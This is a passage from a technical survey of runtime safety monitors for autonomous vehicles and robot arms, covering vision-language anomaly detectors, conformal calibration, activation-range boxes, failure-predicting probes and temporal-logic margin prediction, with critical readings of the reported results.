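If only the first sentence counts as normal, the monitor flags the cyclist but misses the horse. The probabilities add up to 1, so the closest sentence can get a high probability even when none fits the scene. A threshold on the raw similarity would catch the horse in this example, because its highest similarity to any sentence is only 0.20. The designer can set that threshold with a calibration set, as for any other score.

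An engineer can change what counts as normal by editing the list of normal sentences, without retraining the network. If a car gains approval for light rain, the engineer adds "light rain on the road" to the list. Every new sentence takes probability from the others, which changes the false-alarm rate, so the engineer has to recompute the calibration scores. This is quick if the program has stored the image vectors.

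This approach suits the operational design domain (ODD), which is already a written list of conditions. Hodge and colleagues note that safety guarantees may no longer hold once a system leaves its ODD. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four vision-language models as "ODD sensors" that need no task-specific training and can adapt when the definition changes. Like any ODD monitor, they would accept a cyclist if the ODD allows "road users ahead", even if the distance network was trained only on cars.

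A small object can also have little effect on the vector for a whole frame. *VisTa* (2025) applies CLIP to individual objects and uses visual prompts, which direct the model to an object while preserving its surroundings. These prompts improved detection significantly, while richer text without them helped minimally. Better wording for "cyclist" is therefore unlikely to help much if nothing directs the model to the cyclist.

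### Clustering first and describing afterwards

*Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (Greer and Trivedi, 2024) uses text only to explain novel images. Its method clusters the CLIP vectors of a collection of images, merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart to merge, and counts any image still alone as novel. Because it works on a stored collection, it helps a designer sort recordings but does not yet monitor a moving car.

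To test the method, Greer and Trivedi built sets of 500 images that share a feature, such as daylight or the absence of pedestrians, and added one image that breaks the pattern. On images from a car's camera, the method left an average of 14 images unclustered, including the odd one. On images from cameras above a German motorway, it isolated the odd image every time, whether it showed snow, fog or an accident. These results are a best case, because they tuned the clustering threshold separately for each set.

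The method detects an added object more easily than a missing one. It left three images unclustered when it found the single scene with a pedestrian, but 88 when it found the single scene without one. Greer and Trivedi compare this to ordinary descriptions, which list what a scene contains and not everything it lacks. A monitor with this weakness could overlook a missing traffic sign. Some of the other unclustered images were useful finds, such as frames with condensation on the lens or motion blur.

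To explain a novel image, the program first has LLaVA, a vision-language model, caption that image and one image from each cluster. GPT-3.5 then lists what appears only in the novel image's caption. If there are too few comparison images, the list includes ordinary features that happen to be missing from the sample, but if there are too many, every feature may also appear in another caption, leaving the list empty.

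### Asking whether a scene could mislead the vehicle

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects. A Tesla following a truck that carried unlit traffic lights detected them as a stream of real ones. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such unusual combinations of individually ordinary things *semantic anomalies*. A comparison with training images may miss them because traffic lights and trucks are both common in the data.

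Their monitor has two steps. An object detector called OWL-ViT turns the camera image into a list, such as "a traffic light on a truck". It searches for objects and locations from a vocabulary that the designers wrote. The program then inserts the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. The prompt assigns the model the role of fault monitor and has it answer four questions about each object:

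- Is the object common on the road?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
- Could it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classifies each object and the whole scene as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

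Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA on stop signs printed on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant beside the car. It detected 92% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary frames. At two frames per second, that is a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. The monitor did worst in runs with ordinary traffic lights, where it raised false alarms on 46% of frames.

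An anomaly counts as detected if the monitor flags at least one frame in which it appears, but the false-alarm rate is measured per frame. A monitor that flagged 22% of frames at random would therefore also detect 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten frames. The language model probably did better than chance, though, because under the same rules a monitor based on the statistical distance between image features detected only 48% of the anomalies with nearly the same false-alarm rate, 21%.

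### A fast alarm and a slow explanation

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, keep the language model but no longer run it on every frame. Their system, AESOP, first compares the current scene with stored descriptions of scenes in which the robot worked reliably. A small language model turns each description into a vector e, and the simplest version of the score is:

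s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), taken over all stored vectors eᵢ

The score is high when no stored scene is similar. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that the stored scenes get when each is compared with all the others. If a new scene's score exceeds the threshold, a larger language model receives the scene's description and decides whether the robot can continue or should take one of several safe alternatives.

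Sinha and colleagues compared versions of the fast check with slower models on the CARLA scenes from the 2023 study. "Step by step" means the model reasons in text before answering.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet vectors | Object list | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral vectors | Object list | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Object list | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Image | 89% | 10% |
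| CLIP vectors | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP vectors, routes not stored | Image | 99% | 57% |

The MPNet and Mistral monitors received correct object lists from the simulator, while the GPT-4 monitor apparently relied on OWL-ViT's detections, so their advantage over GPT-4 may come partly from better input. The last two rows show how much CLIP depends on familiar surroundings. False alarms rose from 5% to 57% when the stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's mixture of visual and semantic features, which makes a new street look anomalous even when nothing important has changed.

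The choice of model also determines the delay. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, OWL-ViT took 25 ms and MPNet 28 ms, so the fast check could run almost 19 times a second. Mistral took 320 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 9 m. The most accurate check in the table is therefore too slow to run at camera speed. Queries over the network averaged 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, during which the same car would travel 86 m and 524 m. These times are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones can be much faster.

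AESOP's controller allows for the language model's delay by keeping several safe trajectories available for as long as the model may need, which usually makes the robot slow down. In 500 simulated drone flights with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights. In a demonstration with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and GPT-3.5 correctly let the landing continue.

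The slow model can cancel a needless alarm, but it can't catch an anomaly that the fast check missed. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a safe alternative in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If the 89% rate carried over to the CARLA scenes and the errors were independent, GPT-4 with Mistral as the fast check would respond to about 85% of dangerous anomalies (95% × 89%). With MPNet as the fast check, it would respond to about 61%.

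### Naming the features behind a classifier's mistake

A scene description leaves out how the vehicle's own network processes the scene. Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, connect the two for image classifiers. GPT-3 first lists visible attributes of each class, such as "whiskers" for a cat. A second classifier, which takes the original's early features as input, then learns to match each image to these attributes in CLIP's shared space. The failure score is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions:

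s(x) = −Σ p(c|x) ln q(c|x), summed over the classes c

The original classifier outputs the probabilities p, and the attribute-based classifier outputs q. Suppose the original classifier assigns a 90% probability to "dog" for an image of a cat. If the attribute-based classifier also assigns 90% to "dog", the score is 0.33. If it assigns 20%, the score rises to 1.47, and the monitor predicts a mistake.

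One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, with training data that linked each kind to its usual background. DECIDER caught 61% of the classifier's mistakes and accepted 86% of its correct answers. The best of the simpler scores, based on the spread of the classifier's probabilities, caught 49% and accepted 80%. DECIDER's advantage was much smaller on images with noise, blur and similar damage. Its performance also depended heavily on the attribute list. When Subramanyam and colleagues removed five attributes from each class, the share of mistakes caught fell to 49%, no better than the simpler score.

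To explain a mistake, DECIDER adjusts the weight of each attribute until the second classifier gives the same wrong answer as the original. For a cat that the original classified as a dog, this lowered the weight of "thin whiskers". Subramanyam and colleagues take this as a sign that the original classifier relied too little on the whiskers. This evidence is indirect because the procedure changes only the second classifier. The original may have made the same mistake for another reason, such as the sofa in the background. The published explanations are also selected examples, with no measure of their accuracy.

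In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) train a network to compare an object detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model, without using the attribute list. A large angle between the two sets of features predicts that the detector has missed a person. The detector found 64.3% of people across all test images, but 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. A monitor can raise this figure by rejecting crowded scenes, so the share of rejected images also matters. In bad weather, the detector found 71.4% of people in accepted images, only slightly more than the 68.3% with a monitor that used the distance to similar training features. The alarm is clearly relevant to safety because it means the detector may have missed a person, but it doesn't show an operator what made the scene difficult.

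### Calibrating a model's answers on collisions

A vision-language model can also assess a planned manoeuvre directly. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw the car's planned path on the camera image and prompt the model to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. They tested two open models with about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, in CARLA. Used directly, Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe frames and Cosmos flagged 39.1%.

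Marques and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit missed dangers to 10%, calibrating on unsafe frames, meaning those that led to a collision. The memory monitor of Yang and colleagues instead calibrates on ordinary driving and limits false alarms. Suppose a designer has 99 unsafe frames, and the model gives at least 90 of them a danger probability of 3% or more. Setting the alarm threshold at 3% then catches at least 90% of new unsafe frames on average, provided they are exchangeable with the 99. The threshold does not limit false alarms, because the monitor also flags every safe frame that scores 3% or more.

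The full method uses a simple classifier to estimate the danger from the vision-language model's internal values, rather than from the probabilities of the model's two possible answers. It also adjusts the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to calibration frames similar to the current one.

| Method | Qwen: unsafe frames flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: unsafe frames flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
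|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Same threshold for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Answer probabilities instead of internal values | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The full method came close to its 90% target on 15,321 test frames, but only about a quarter of its alarms were for real dangers. Unsafe frames made up 16% of this test but would be far rarer in ordinary driving, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct there. Adapting the threshold to the scene raised both the detections and the false alarms. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show whether this step separates safe from unsafe frames better or only makes the monitor raise alarms more readily.

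The last row suggests that the model's internal values contain information about danger that its answer doesn't express well. A monitor using the answer probabilities had to flag almost everything to meet its target. Using the internal values requires access to them, which rules out many commercial systems.

Marques and colleagues held out whole scenarios for testing and acknowledge that the frames may not be exchangeable, so the 90% is a measured result and not a guarantee for new roads. The scenarios all involve sudden braking, pedestrians on the road, or a wall across it, so the experiment shows little about how the monitor would handle other kinds of hazard.

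### Delay and false alarms in driving and manipulation

Some newer driving models produce both a written explanation and a planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether the two agree. If the explanation describes a stop but the path continues through the junction, at least one is wrong. A rule-based monitor took 2.1 ms on one processor core but was the least accurate at finding such contradictions. Monitors that use a language model as the judge were slower, but one using Jev 1.14 produced more than ten verdicts per second, which is fast enough for a car that updates its plan every 100 ms.

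A check for contradictions between the text and the path misses a dangerous manoeuvre when the two agree on it. On 15 difficult plans, all of them unsafe, the rule-based check flagged four, while SelfOracle, an autoencoder monitor, flagged one or two depending on the version. With so few plans, these results give only a rough idea of how the monitors compare.

A monitor for a robot arm may agree with people and still fail to predict the arm's mistakes. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a learned controller that places coloured blocks in bowls. In some runs, they added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the runs with a lookalike and 16% of those with an unrelated object, which was close to human judgement. But with a lookalike on the table, it flagged 83% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones, so its alarms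 did not help predict failure. The arm failed in about 30% of runs even without an extra object, often by reaching for an empty part of the table, and no one could have predicted those failures from a description of the objects.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) studies *vision-language-action* models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. It defines a good monitor as one that rarely flags successful runs and detects failures early. The average detection time covers only the failures the monitor catches. A monitor that detects one obvious failure after a second and misses nine gradual ones would have an excellent average, so the average means little without the detection rate.

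A robot arm can often pause while a language model works, but the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. The survey also describes a faster monitor, RC-NF, which learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. RC-NF produces an out-of-distribution signal in less than 100 ms, and the robot can then return to an earlier state or replan the task. The signal has no written explanation, so an operator who wants one would also need a slower model.

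### Missing objects, unfamiliar wording and misleading explanations

A language model that receives only a list of objects cannot reason about anything missing from that list. In the CARLA test, OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced its output with correct descriptions, detection rose from 92% to 100% and false alarms fell from 22% to 8%, so most of the errors came from the descriptions. The correct descriptions covered every anomaly by design, but in practice a designer has to write the vocabulary before knowing which objects will appear.

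Grounding the text in detected objects helps only as far as the detector is reliable. Elhafsi and colleagues also measured how often each monitor detected mistakes by the car's object detector on ordinary roads. The language model caught 9% of these mistakes, with a false-alarm rate of 42%. SCOD, which estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 46%. SCOD had caught only 30% of the semantic anomalies. The two monitors find different problems, which is a good reason to run both, though together they would raise more false alarms.

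Giving the image directly to a vision-language model avoids a fixed vocabulary and keeps details that a list leaves out, but the model can still be unreliable outside its own training distribution. Language models are also sensitive to wording. Elhafsi and colleagues found that changing the order of the objects could reverse the model's verdict, and that its reasoning often copied the examples in the prompt. The model also treated "a house on the sidewalk" as an obstruction when the house was beside the sidewalk. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A designer can measure the remaining sensitivity to order by shuffling the list and counting how often the answer changes.

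Calibrating on the vehicle's own data addresses part of this problem by setting the threshold according to how the model behaves on that vehicle's roads. But in the CLIP result, 57% of ordinary frames on new routes exceeded a threshold that came from 95% of the stored ordinary scenes. A fleet would therefore need to collect new calibration data before entering a new district.

A fluent explanation can also be unrelated to the alarm. Greer and Trivedi's method selects the novel image using the distance between image vectors, and two other models write the explanation without access to that distance. One explanation, apparently for the image that introduced a pedestrian, begins with a parked red car and its antenna and only later mentions a person walking a dog. AESOP similarly separates detection from explanation. Its language model receives the scene description but not the reason for the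 high score, so it assesses the scene afresh.

AESOP's fast check allows a more direct explanation. A program could delete one object at a time from the description and recompute the score. If the score drops below the threshold only when "keyboard on the ground" is missing, the keyboard caused the alarm. With MPNet, each deletion would take about 28 ms, so ten objects would take roughly 0.3 seconds. The program could also display the most similar stored scene, much as the memory monitor displays its closest training image.

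When one model produces both the explanation and the driving plan, the explanation may not reflect what determines the plan. *Lost in Fog* (2026) compared a driving model's outputs for clean images and disturbed copies, and treated any change in the explanation as an alarm. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of cases where the planned path moved by more than 5 m, with 4.1% false alarms. With severe noise, it caught 63.3%, and false alarms rose to 27.1%. The model kept writing coherent explanations while its planned path failed. The test also needs a clean copy of every image, which isn't available when a car is driving in fog.

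## Monitoring the learned controller and predicting failure

A learned controller, such as a steering network, can face distribution shift when its observations or the system's dynamics change, or when its own errors take it to unfamiliar positions. Many of these shifts are harmless, and a controller can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. A useful alarm therefore has to predict failure itself, early enough for a backup to take over.

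### Changed dynamics without a failure

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network on a standard control exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then pushes the cart left or right. They then changed gravity, the pole's length or the pole's mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each setting. For each simulation, they measured how likely the motion was under the training distribution and how far the pole and cart stayed from their safety limits of 12 degrees of tilt and 2.4 units from the centre.

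For many settings, the likelihood fell sharply while the safety margin stayed high, so a monitor based only on the likelihood would have raised many needless alarms. On average, the network performed well despite changes in the pole's mass, but did worse as gravity increased and in one range of pole lengths. However, a slow drift has little time to become dangerous in twenty steps, so longer runs might have shown more failures.

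Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue from such cases that monitors should check safety properties directly. They point to medical monitors, where needless alarms have led to alarm fatigue and endangered patients. They also object to the usual practice of having the network abstain from a decision when its input looks strange, because nothing then controls the vehicle if no person is available to help.

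### Reflective walls and a laser scanner

In tests on the one-tenth-scale racing car, a change in the observations led to crashes. The car drives at constant throttle and steers by laser scanner (LiDAR). None of the 12 versions of its network crashed in the training simulator. On the real track, a shiny wall can deflect a beam away from the scanner, so the beam returns late or not at all. The scan then shows free space where the wall stands, and the car may steer into the wall at a corner. Yang and colleagues report that in earlier work on this car, artificially removing the reflections led to safer runs, which suggests that the reflections helped cause the crashes.

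Nobody had labelled the scans that contained reflections, so Yang and colleagues tested whether their memory monitor could predict the crashes. They repeated each row of distances to form a two-dimensional array so that they could use the same SSIM distance as for camera images. They state that 55 of the 236 runs in the 2024 test ended in a crash, but their percentages fit 56, and the counts in this table are based on those percentages.

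| Monitor | Crashes predicted in time | Alarms in runs without a crash | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories, windows of 20 scans | 42 of 56 | 10 of 180 | 14 steps |
| Memories, windows of 10 scans | 51 of 56 | 35 of 180 | 25 steps |
| Reconstruction error | 48 of 56 | 173 of 180 | 120 steps |
| β-VAE | 55 of 56 | 178 of 180 | 130 steps |

The first row shows the setting reported earlier, in which 10 of the 57 flagged runs ended without a crash. By the same arithmetic, the monitor also flagged five other runs that crashed, but those flags probably came too late to count as predictions.

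Both autoencoders predicted more crashes than this setting did, but they also flagged nearly all the harmless runs. The β-VAE's average warning of 130 steps therefore means little, because an alarm that goes off in almost every run will usually go off long before a crash. The autoencoders may have reacted to general differences between real and simulated scans, which are present in every real run.

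The memory monitor's results are probably optimistic, because Yang and colleagues tried many settings on these runs and reported some of the best. The 2022 version predicted 82% of the crashes about ten steps ahead, and 22.7% of its predictions were false. The newer monitor's statistical bound therefore didn't clearly improve its crash predictions, since the bound doesn't limit alarms in runs that contain a shift but no crash.

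### Painted lines that don't always cause a crash

The test with misleading lines painted on the road shows the difference between novelty and danger more clearly. The 2024 monitor flagged all 105 altered runs, but the car followed the lines into a fence in only 64 of them and took the corner safely in the other 41. The monitor was therefore right about the painted lines in every run, but treating its flags as crash predictions would have produced false alarms in 39% of them.

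The 2022 paper reports 69 crashes in the same 105 runs, but its published error rates are consistent with 64. With a stricter alarm setting, the 2022 monitor caught every crash and flagged only five harmless runs, but its average warning was five frames, or half a second. A looser setting gave 16 frames of warning and flagged nine harmless runs. The 2024 monitor gave 60 frames of warning but raised alarms in all 41 harmless runs.

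A novelty score can separate the two groups because the car's behaviour changes what the camera records. A car that ignores the lines sees a familiar corner with some paint on it, while a car that follows them approaches the fence from an angle missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues observe that the crash runs depart further from the training data. With a strict threshold, a detector can flag the car's deviation without flagging the paint, but only after the error has begun. A designer who wants early warnings and few false alarms needs a signal other than image novelty.

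### Attention maps and ranges of normal activations

One alternative is to examine how the network processes its input. A *saliency map*, or attention map, marks the pixels that most influenced a network's output. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the error of PilotNet, which steers a car from camera images. The second network predicted the error better from saliency maps than from the images. Both networks were less accurate in sharp turns, where a car has less room for steering error, than in slight ones, such as those on highways. This kind of predictor must be trained on examples with known errors, so it may miss failures unlike any in those examples.

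ThirdEye, a later monitor, doesn't need examples of failure. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), ThirdEye turns each attention map into a score, either by averaging the map's pixels or by measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the map. SelfOracle's autoencoder reconstructs the camera image instead.

ThirdEye's two scores can give different results. Suppose a steering network's attention map normally has a value of 0.9 at the 10% of pixels along the lane markings and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.09. If the attention moves to a tree's shadow of the same size, the first score doesn't change because the average is still 0.09. An autoencoder trained on normal maps would probably reconstruct the new map poorly, which would raise the second score. With either score, the monitor can show the map to an operator,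 but the map may not reflect what actually determines the steering.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, monitor the values of the network's neurons, called activations. They run the training images through an image classifier and record the activations in a layer near the output. For each class, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every neuron in that layer. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the activations fall inside a box for the predicted class, and otherwise gives a warning.

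In their small example, the monitor checks two neurons. The training inputs for one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class with activations of 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the answer. If the activations are 0.10 and 0.35, it warns, because 0.10 is outside the first neuron's range.

The check needs only two comparisons per neuron. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered shapes that fit the activations more closely, but kept boxes partly because they need little memory to store and little computation to check. However, a box accepts any combination of values within its ranges. If two neurons always rise together from 0 to 1 in training, the box also accepts 0 in one and 1 in the other, although the network never produced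 that pair. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by clustering each class's activations and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

A box never rejects an input that helped to build it, but it can reject new ordinary inputs. If a new value is exchangeable with m training values, the chance that it falls outside their range is at most about 2/(m + 1). With 5,000 training images and 256 neurons, up to 10% of ordinary images could therefore have at least one neuron out of range. Widening the boxes reduces these false warnings but lets more unfamiliar inputs pass. Henzinger and colleagues suggest widening a box when the values that cause false warnings lie just outside it, and they treat a value far outside as a sign that the training data were insufficient.

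Their experiments use image classifiers. A steering network has no classes, so a designer would need a substitute, such as a separate set of boxes for each range of steering angles. The alarm can show which neuron left its range and by how much, but an operator learns little from this unless someone has worked out what the neuron responds to.

### Early warnings in a robot-arm model

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) uses activations to predict failures over time. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. Mahato and Ren ran it 20 times on each of five simulated manipulation tasks. It completed 57 of the 100 attempts with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

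The rectangle did not change the simulated scene, and each attempt began from the same position as its counterpart with normal images. The arm's later positions differed only because the model acted on altered images, so a change in the observations led to new states.

To predict these failures, Mahato and Ren recorded the activations of one layer at every step and trained a *linear probe* on them. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that failure is near. In the failed attempts with the rectangle, they tested whether the probe gave the last 15 steps before a failure higher probabilities than the other steps. The probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler monitor, which slightly altered the image several times and measured how much the model's actions varied, reached 0.496, no better than guessing.

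The probe's high score comes from an easy test. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks with the same starting positions and random seed, so it may have recognised particular attempts. When no specific error occurred, they set the time of failure at the end of the attempt, so the probe could also have scored well by detecting that an attempt had run for a long time. They acknowledge these problems and describe the result as a separation of past data, not a prediction for new attempts.

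When the image was shifted sideways instead of partly covered, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still better than chance, so the probe doesn't respond only to black rectangles, but it could be responding to poor images in general. A third alteration, which changed the colours, couldn't test the probe because none of those 100 attempts failed. This is odd, because 43 attempts failed with unaltered images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

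The probe also gave frequent warnings with normal images. Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from these runs, and the layer-16 probe still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. The warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, but each one would interrupt the task if the robot stopped to wait for help. Some may have been justified, because the model often fails with normal images. To count the false warnings fairly, researchers would need new runs in which they counted warnings separately for successful and failed attempts.

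### Familiar images in which a detector misses people

Controllers often depend on an object detector, and a detector can miss a person in a photograph that resembles its training data. Zimmermann and colleagues define an image as unsafe if the detector misses at least one person in it. They train the monitor described earlier on photographs labeled this way.

On ordinary photographs, the monitor distinguished safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%. Three novelty scores based on the detector's own features reached only 52.5 to 54.3%. In the images that the novelty monitors accepted, the detector found about 65% of the people, barely more than the 64.3% it found without a monitor. These photographs weren't unusual, so there was almost no novelty to detect.

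The novelty scores did better on drawings, paintings, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather, where the detector more often misses people in the images that look unusual. The best novelty score reached an average AUROC of 68.9%, and the trained monitor reached 80.3%. The monitor had the advantage of learning from examples of the detector's mistakes, while the novelty scores used only images that the detector had handled correctly.

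A monitor can rank images fairly well under a shift and still accept far too many unsafe ones, because its threshold was set under different conditions. With a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs, the detector found on average only 34.2% of the people in the unfamiliar images that the trained monitor accepted, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results support this only for the familiar ones.

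### Predicting that the vehicle will break a safety rule

Lin and colleagues monitor the safety rule itself by predicting where the vehicle will be over the next few steps and calculating how close it will come to breaking the rule, allowing for error in the prediction. Designers write the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", so a rule might require a car to drive slowly until it is far enough from an obstacle.

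Each rule has a *robustness value*, which is positive when the vehicle obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. For a rule that the car must always stay more than a distance c from every obstacle, the value is:

ρ = min d(car, obstacle) − c, taken over all obstacles and all steps up to the horizon H

This value is a margin in metres. A rule that combines different quantities is harder to interpret. In the pole-balancing exercise, the margin is the smaller of 12 minus the tilt in degrees and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre. The second term is never above 2.4, so a tilt of less than 9.6 degrees has no effect on the margin. A designer who wants both limits to count equally has to rescale them first.

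In the experiments, a network predicts the next five positions from the last five recorded states, which gives a predicted margin ρ̂. Five steps later, the monitor can calculate the true margin ρ and the error ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. It collects these errors and chooses a bound C that most of them do not exceed. The interval for the true margin runs from ρ̂ − C upwards, and the alarm sounds if ρ̂ − C is below zero.

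*Adaptive conformal prediction* decides how many past errors the bound should cover. Ordinary conformal methods need calibration data that are exchangeable with the new data, as the p-values described earlier do. The adaptive version instead corrects itself after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the share of errors that the designer allows to exceed the bound, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded it and 0 otherwise. The monitor sets C so that a share 1 − δₜ of the past errors lies at or below it. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values Lin and colleagues use, each error above the bound lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next bound more conservative. Each error within the bound raises δₜ by 0.0005. The two effects cancel when one error in ten exceeds the bound.

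### A minimum-distance rule, step by step

For example, a small car must stay more than 0.3 m from the walls. All the other numbers here are invented. The network predicts that the car's distance from the nearest wall over the next five steps will be 0.62, 0.55, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.43 m. The predicted margin is 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13 m.

The three largest of the monitor's ten past errors are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12 m. With δₜ = 0.1, the bound is the ninth smallest error, 0.08 m. The true margin should therefore be at least 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05 m, and the monitor raises no alarm.

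The scanner then loses several beams, and the car starts to turn less sharply than the network predicts. The next three errors are 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 m. The first two exceed the bound at the time and lower δₜ to 0.091. With 13 errors, the bound is now the twelfth smallest, 0.16 m. If the predicted margin is again 0.13 m, the larger bound puts the lower limit at −0.03 m, and the alarm sounds because the car may come within 0.27 m of the wall.

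### How well the predictions worked

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the small racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide, removing up to five of its 21 laser beams or adding noise. They also tested a simulated race car whose controller had trained with one other vehicle and now met up to five. The table gives the share of rule violations that each version of the monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

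| Version | Five beams missing | Strongest noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin alone | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| With the adaptive interval | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| With the interval and retraining | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

The interval caught more violations in every test but also raised more false alarms. It helped least when beams were missing. The prediction network's only inputs are the car's position, speed and heading, and it was trained on runs in which the scanner worked, so it probably predicted that the car would turn at the corner as usual. The interval can correct for this only after some errors have appeared, and each error becomes known five steps late, so it helps little when the car meets the fault just before its first corner.

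In the last version, the monitor saves stretches of driving that the network predicted badly. It clusters them, trains an additional network for each cluster, and chooses the network that best matches the current motion. This training takes thousands of passes over the saved data, so it can't happen during an emergency. The 94% therefore applies to a car whose monitor has already learned from the same fault, including from runs that crashed. For a fault the monitor hasn't seen before, the 56% in the row above is a better estimate.

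Even the best version gives little warning. It predicts five steps ahead and, in the test with missing beams, warned an average of 4.75 steps before a violation. A longer horizon would help a slower vehicle or a human operator, but it would usually increase prediction errors and false alarms.

*Robust conformal prediction*, a rival method by Zhao and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the shift stays below a limit the designer sets in advance. The shifts in these experiments exceeded that limit, and the method predicted only 45% of the violations when five beams were missing.

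### What the adaptive guarantee covers

The adaptive guarantee holds for any shift, but it concerns an average over time. After T steps, the average probability that the true margin lies in the interval is at least:

1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ)

With the published settings and a run of 200 steps, the last term is 0.105, so the guaranteed coverage is 79.5% instead of the target 90%. The guarantee comes within one percentage point of that target only after 2,100 steps.

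A bound can also have high average coverage and still fail at the worst moments. One that holds on every straight and fails at every corner can still reach 90%, because most steps are on the straights. This is a realistic worry, since Lin and colleagues report that the measured rates drop suddenly at places that are hard to drive through safely, such as sharp corners. A designer could check for this by measuring coverage separately in the steps before each violation.

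The method also assumes that the monitor has error-free information about the vehicle's state, the map and every obstacle. On the track with shiny walls, a monitor that measured distances with the laser scanner would calculate a large margin where the scan falsely shows free space. A stored map of the walls and an independent measurement of the car's position would avoid this. But on a public road, the map wouldn't include cyclists, so the margin would again depend on a detector that may miss people.

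### A readable alarm without a cause

Because the margin is a minimum, one obstacle and one future step determine it, and the monitor can report both. In the worked example, it could display "may come within 0.27 m of the left wall in five steps; limit 0.30 m". An operator can understand this message without knowing anything about the network, and a safety engineer can trace it to a written requirement. The monitor also does not raise an alarm for harmless novelty, such as painted lines that the car drives past correctly, as long as the predicted path stays clear of obstacles.

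The calculation uses only positions, distances and past errors, so it can't show why the car is heading for the wall. Missing laser beams, a reflective surface, a worn tyre or a badly trained network could all produce the same alarm. A growing bound C is a clue, because it means the car's recent movements have differed from the prediction network's output, but this also has many possible causes. To find the cause, a designer has to look at the sensor data from just before the alarm, for instance by comparing those scans with their closest memories.

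## Whether the explanations are accurate and help people

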